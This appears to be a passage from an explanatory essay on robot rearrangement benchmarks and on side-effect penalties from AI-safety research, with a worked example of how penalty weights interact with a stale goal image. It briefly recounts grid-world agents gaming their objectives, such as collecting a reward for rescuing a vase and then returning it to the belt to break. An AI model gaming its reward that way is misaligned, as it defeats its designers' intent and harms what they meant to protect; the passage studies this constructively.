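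Later methods did much better on the version that requires memory. *SplatR* (2024), which builds a three-dimensional model of the room, reports a partial-credit score of 36.35%. Liu and colleagues scored 40.6% and fully succeeded in 18.5% of tasks.

None of these scores shows how often a robot disturbed something. Suppose one robot restores every object in 40% of rooms and displaces an extra object in each of the other rooms. Another restores two of five objects in every room and never disturbs anything else. Both average 40%, although most users would much prefer the second.

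Liu and colleagues also report the number of misplaced objects at the end divided by the number at the start. Their method had an average ratio of 0.633. Two earlier methods had ratios of 1.006 and 1.015, so those robots left slightly more objects misplaced than they found. A ratio below 1 can still include unwanted changes, since a robot that restores three objects and displaces one has a net gain of two. Liu and colleagues separately classify failures in which the robot altered an object that should have stayed put. They report that their method reduced these failures, and that the method's most common problem was failing to notice changes.

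RoomR's simulator also prevents some accidents. In the original version, the command to open an object works only if the object's state differs from the goal, so a robot can't open the wrong cupboard. The command also sets the object to exactly the right state. When the robot puts down an object near its goal position, the software moves it to that exact position. A real arm has no such help, so it might disturb more than these scores suggest.

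In *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot a picture of a room from above and asked it to move up to six pieces of furniture to match. The best method, which knew the exact position of everything, succeeded in 30.20% of rooms. A policy that learned by imitation succeeded in 19.09%, but on average it left the furniture 1.7% further from the goal layout than at the start, and 11.6% further in rooms with two or three pieces to move. Mostly, the robot picked up a piece and then failed to put it in the right spot. It couldn't knock furniture out of place, because the simulator blocks any movement that would cause a collision.

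Chen and colleagues describe overhead pictures as an "unambiguous" way to specify such goals. That is true in their benchmark, where the starting layout is a disturbed copy of the goal layout. It could also be true in a home if the user makes the picture as the researchers suggest, by scanning the room and dragging a sofa to a new place on the screen. An old picture of the room would still be ambiguous.

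Other benchmarks count only progress on the task. *Hierarchical Object-Oriented POMDP Planning for Object Rearrangement* (2024) scores a planning method by the share of objects it moves to their goals. In some of its scenes, the robot has to move objects that block its path. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, for a 2025 competition in simulated household tasks, ranks entries by the fraction of a task's goal conditions they satisfy. A disturbed phone would lower that score only if one of the conditions concerned the phone.

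*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to measuring unwanted contact, because it records how often a robot commits to the wrong object. Across seven tasks, this happened in 92 of 241 runs, or 38%. The rate was 61.3% when the robot had to reach for a particular plate and 4.2% when it had to put down a carving knife. Most scenes contained several objects of the same kind as the target, so these errors suggest the robot often couldn't tell which one was meant. They don't show whether the wrong object ended up somewhere else.

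Direct counts of robots moving irrelevant objects to match a goal image remain rare, and none of these benchmarks provides one. *Grasp, See, and Place* shows that a robot can remove objects because they are missing from the goal image, but that robot was trained to do so. RoomR's software already computes most of what a direct count would need, because it has to identify newly misplaced objects to calculate the partial-credit score. Reporting the average number of these objects would give a disturbance rate with almost no extra work. To test for copying, RoomR's designers could also place one extra object differently in the goal and starting scenes, exclude it from the scored task, and record whether the robot moves it to its position in the goal scene.

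### Penalties for side effects

A scoring rule judges the scene after the robot has finished. Researchers in AI safety have also tried to build caution into the robot's objective, so that it avoids unnecessary changes even if nobody has listed them. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

$$\text{total} = \text{task reward} - \beta \times \text{deviation from a baseline}.$$

The software compares the current state with a baseline, such as the scene before the agent acted. The weight $\beta$ sets how much deviations from the baseline count.

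Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure deviation by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let $R(x; y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. For a current state $s_t$ and a baseline $s'_t$, the deviation is

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

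where $S$ is the set of all states. Suppose the phone could be in any of nine places on the table or in a bin that the arm can't reach into. Dropping it into the bin makes nine-tenths of all states unreachable, so the deviation is close to 0.9. Pushing it to another place on the table gives a deviation near zero, because the arm can push it back.

The researchers tested several baselines in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it was. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would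 have broken if the agent had done nothing. Using the reachability measure and comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of a list of states. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty is

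$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

An action is penalised heavily if it makes the auxiliary goals much harder or much easier for the agent to achieve. In grid worlds, this penalty made agents cautious even when the auxiliary goals were random and unrelated to what the designers cared about. For example, an agent avoided pushing a crate into a corner where the crate would be stuck permanently. In a 2020 follow-up, Turner and other colleagues used a single random auxiliary goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

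A third approach uses the starting scene as evidence of what people want. Rohin Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. For each possible set of preferences $\theta$, the software adds up the probabilities of all the past events that could have produced the observed state $s_0$:

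$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

The software then looks for preferences that make the observed state likely, taking into account how plausible those preferences were beforehand. In grid worlds, an agent told only to reach a door learned this way to walk around a vase. It failed to protect a vase that was too far away for the person to have broken in the time the software considered, because finding that vase intact was no evidence that the person cared about it.

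This method might teach a robot not to break the phone. It would teach the robot less about where the phone should lie, because a phone stays where somebody drops it, so its position may reflect no effort.

### When the goal image itself demands the change

All of these tests used simulated grids, and none gave the agent a goal image. A fresh goal image and a side-effect penalty would mostly have the same effect, since both discourage the robot from moving the phone. A stale image rewards the robot for removing the phone, while a penalty based on the starting scene discourages it from doing so. What the robot does then depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted.

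Suppose that putting the mug on the tray reduces the mismatch with the photograph by 900, as in the earlier example, and removing the phone reduces it by 400. The robot also pays a penalty of $\beta$ for every object it moves from its starting position. It will then move an object only if the reduction is larger than $\beta$:

- If $\beta$ is below 400, it moves the mug and removes the phone.
- If $\beta$ is between 400 and 900, it moves only the mug.
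- If $\beta$ is above 900, it does nothing.

A designer could find a suitable weight in this case, but no weight works for the book, because moving it to its place in the photograph reduces the mismatch by 1600. Any weight large enough to stop the robot from moving the book also stops it from moving the mug. With a weight between 900 and 1600, the robot would move the book and leave the mug, which is worse than having no penalty. The penalty applies to both intended and unintended changes, so it can separate them only if the intended change happens to reduce the mismatch more.

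The penalty's effect also depends on how the software measures deviation. A penalty based on reachability would strongly discourage throwing the phone into a bin but hardly affect moving the book across the table, which the arm can undo. This may be the right priority, since irreversible changes are the most serious, but the robot could still make any reversible change that brings the scene closer to the photograph.

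The penalty's effect also depends on its baseline. Using the goal image as the baseline would give the robot another reason to remove the phone. Using the starting scene protects the phone, but it also gives the robot a reason to undo any changes the user makes in the meantime, as a goal image that is never updated would. Comparing each action with doing nothing avoids this, since the user's changes would have happened anyway.

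The conflict disappears if the robot has separate information about what the user wants moved, such as a goal mask that keeps only the mug. The mask alone would leave the phone and the book unprotected, but a penalty for changing anything except the mug protects them. Almost any positive weight on that penalty works if the robot can reach the tray without disturbing anything. If every route disturbs something, the weight determines whether the robot still delivers the mug.
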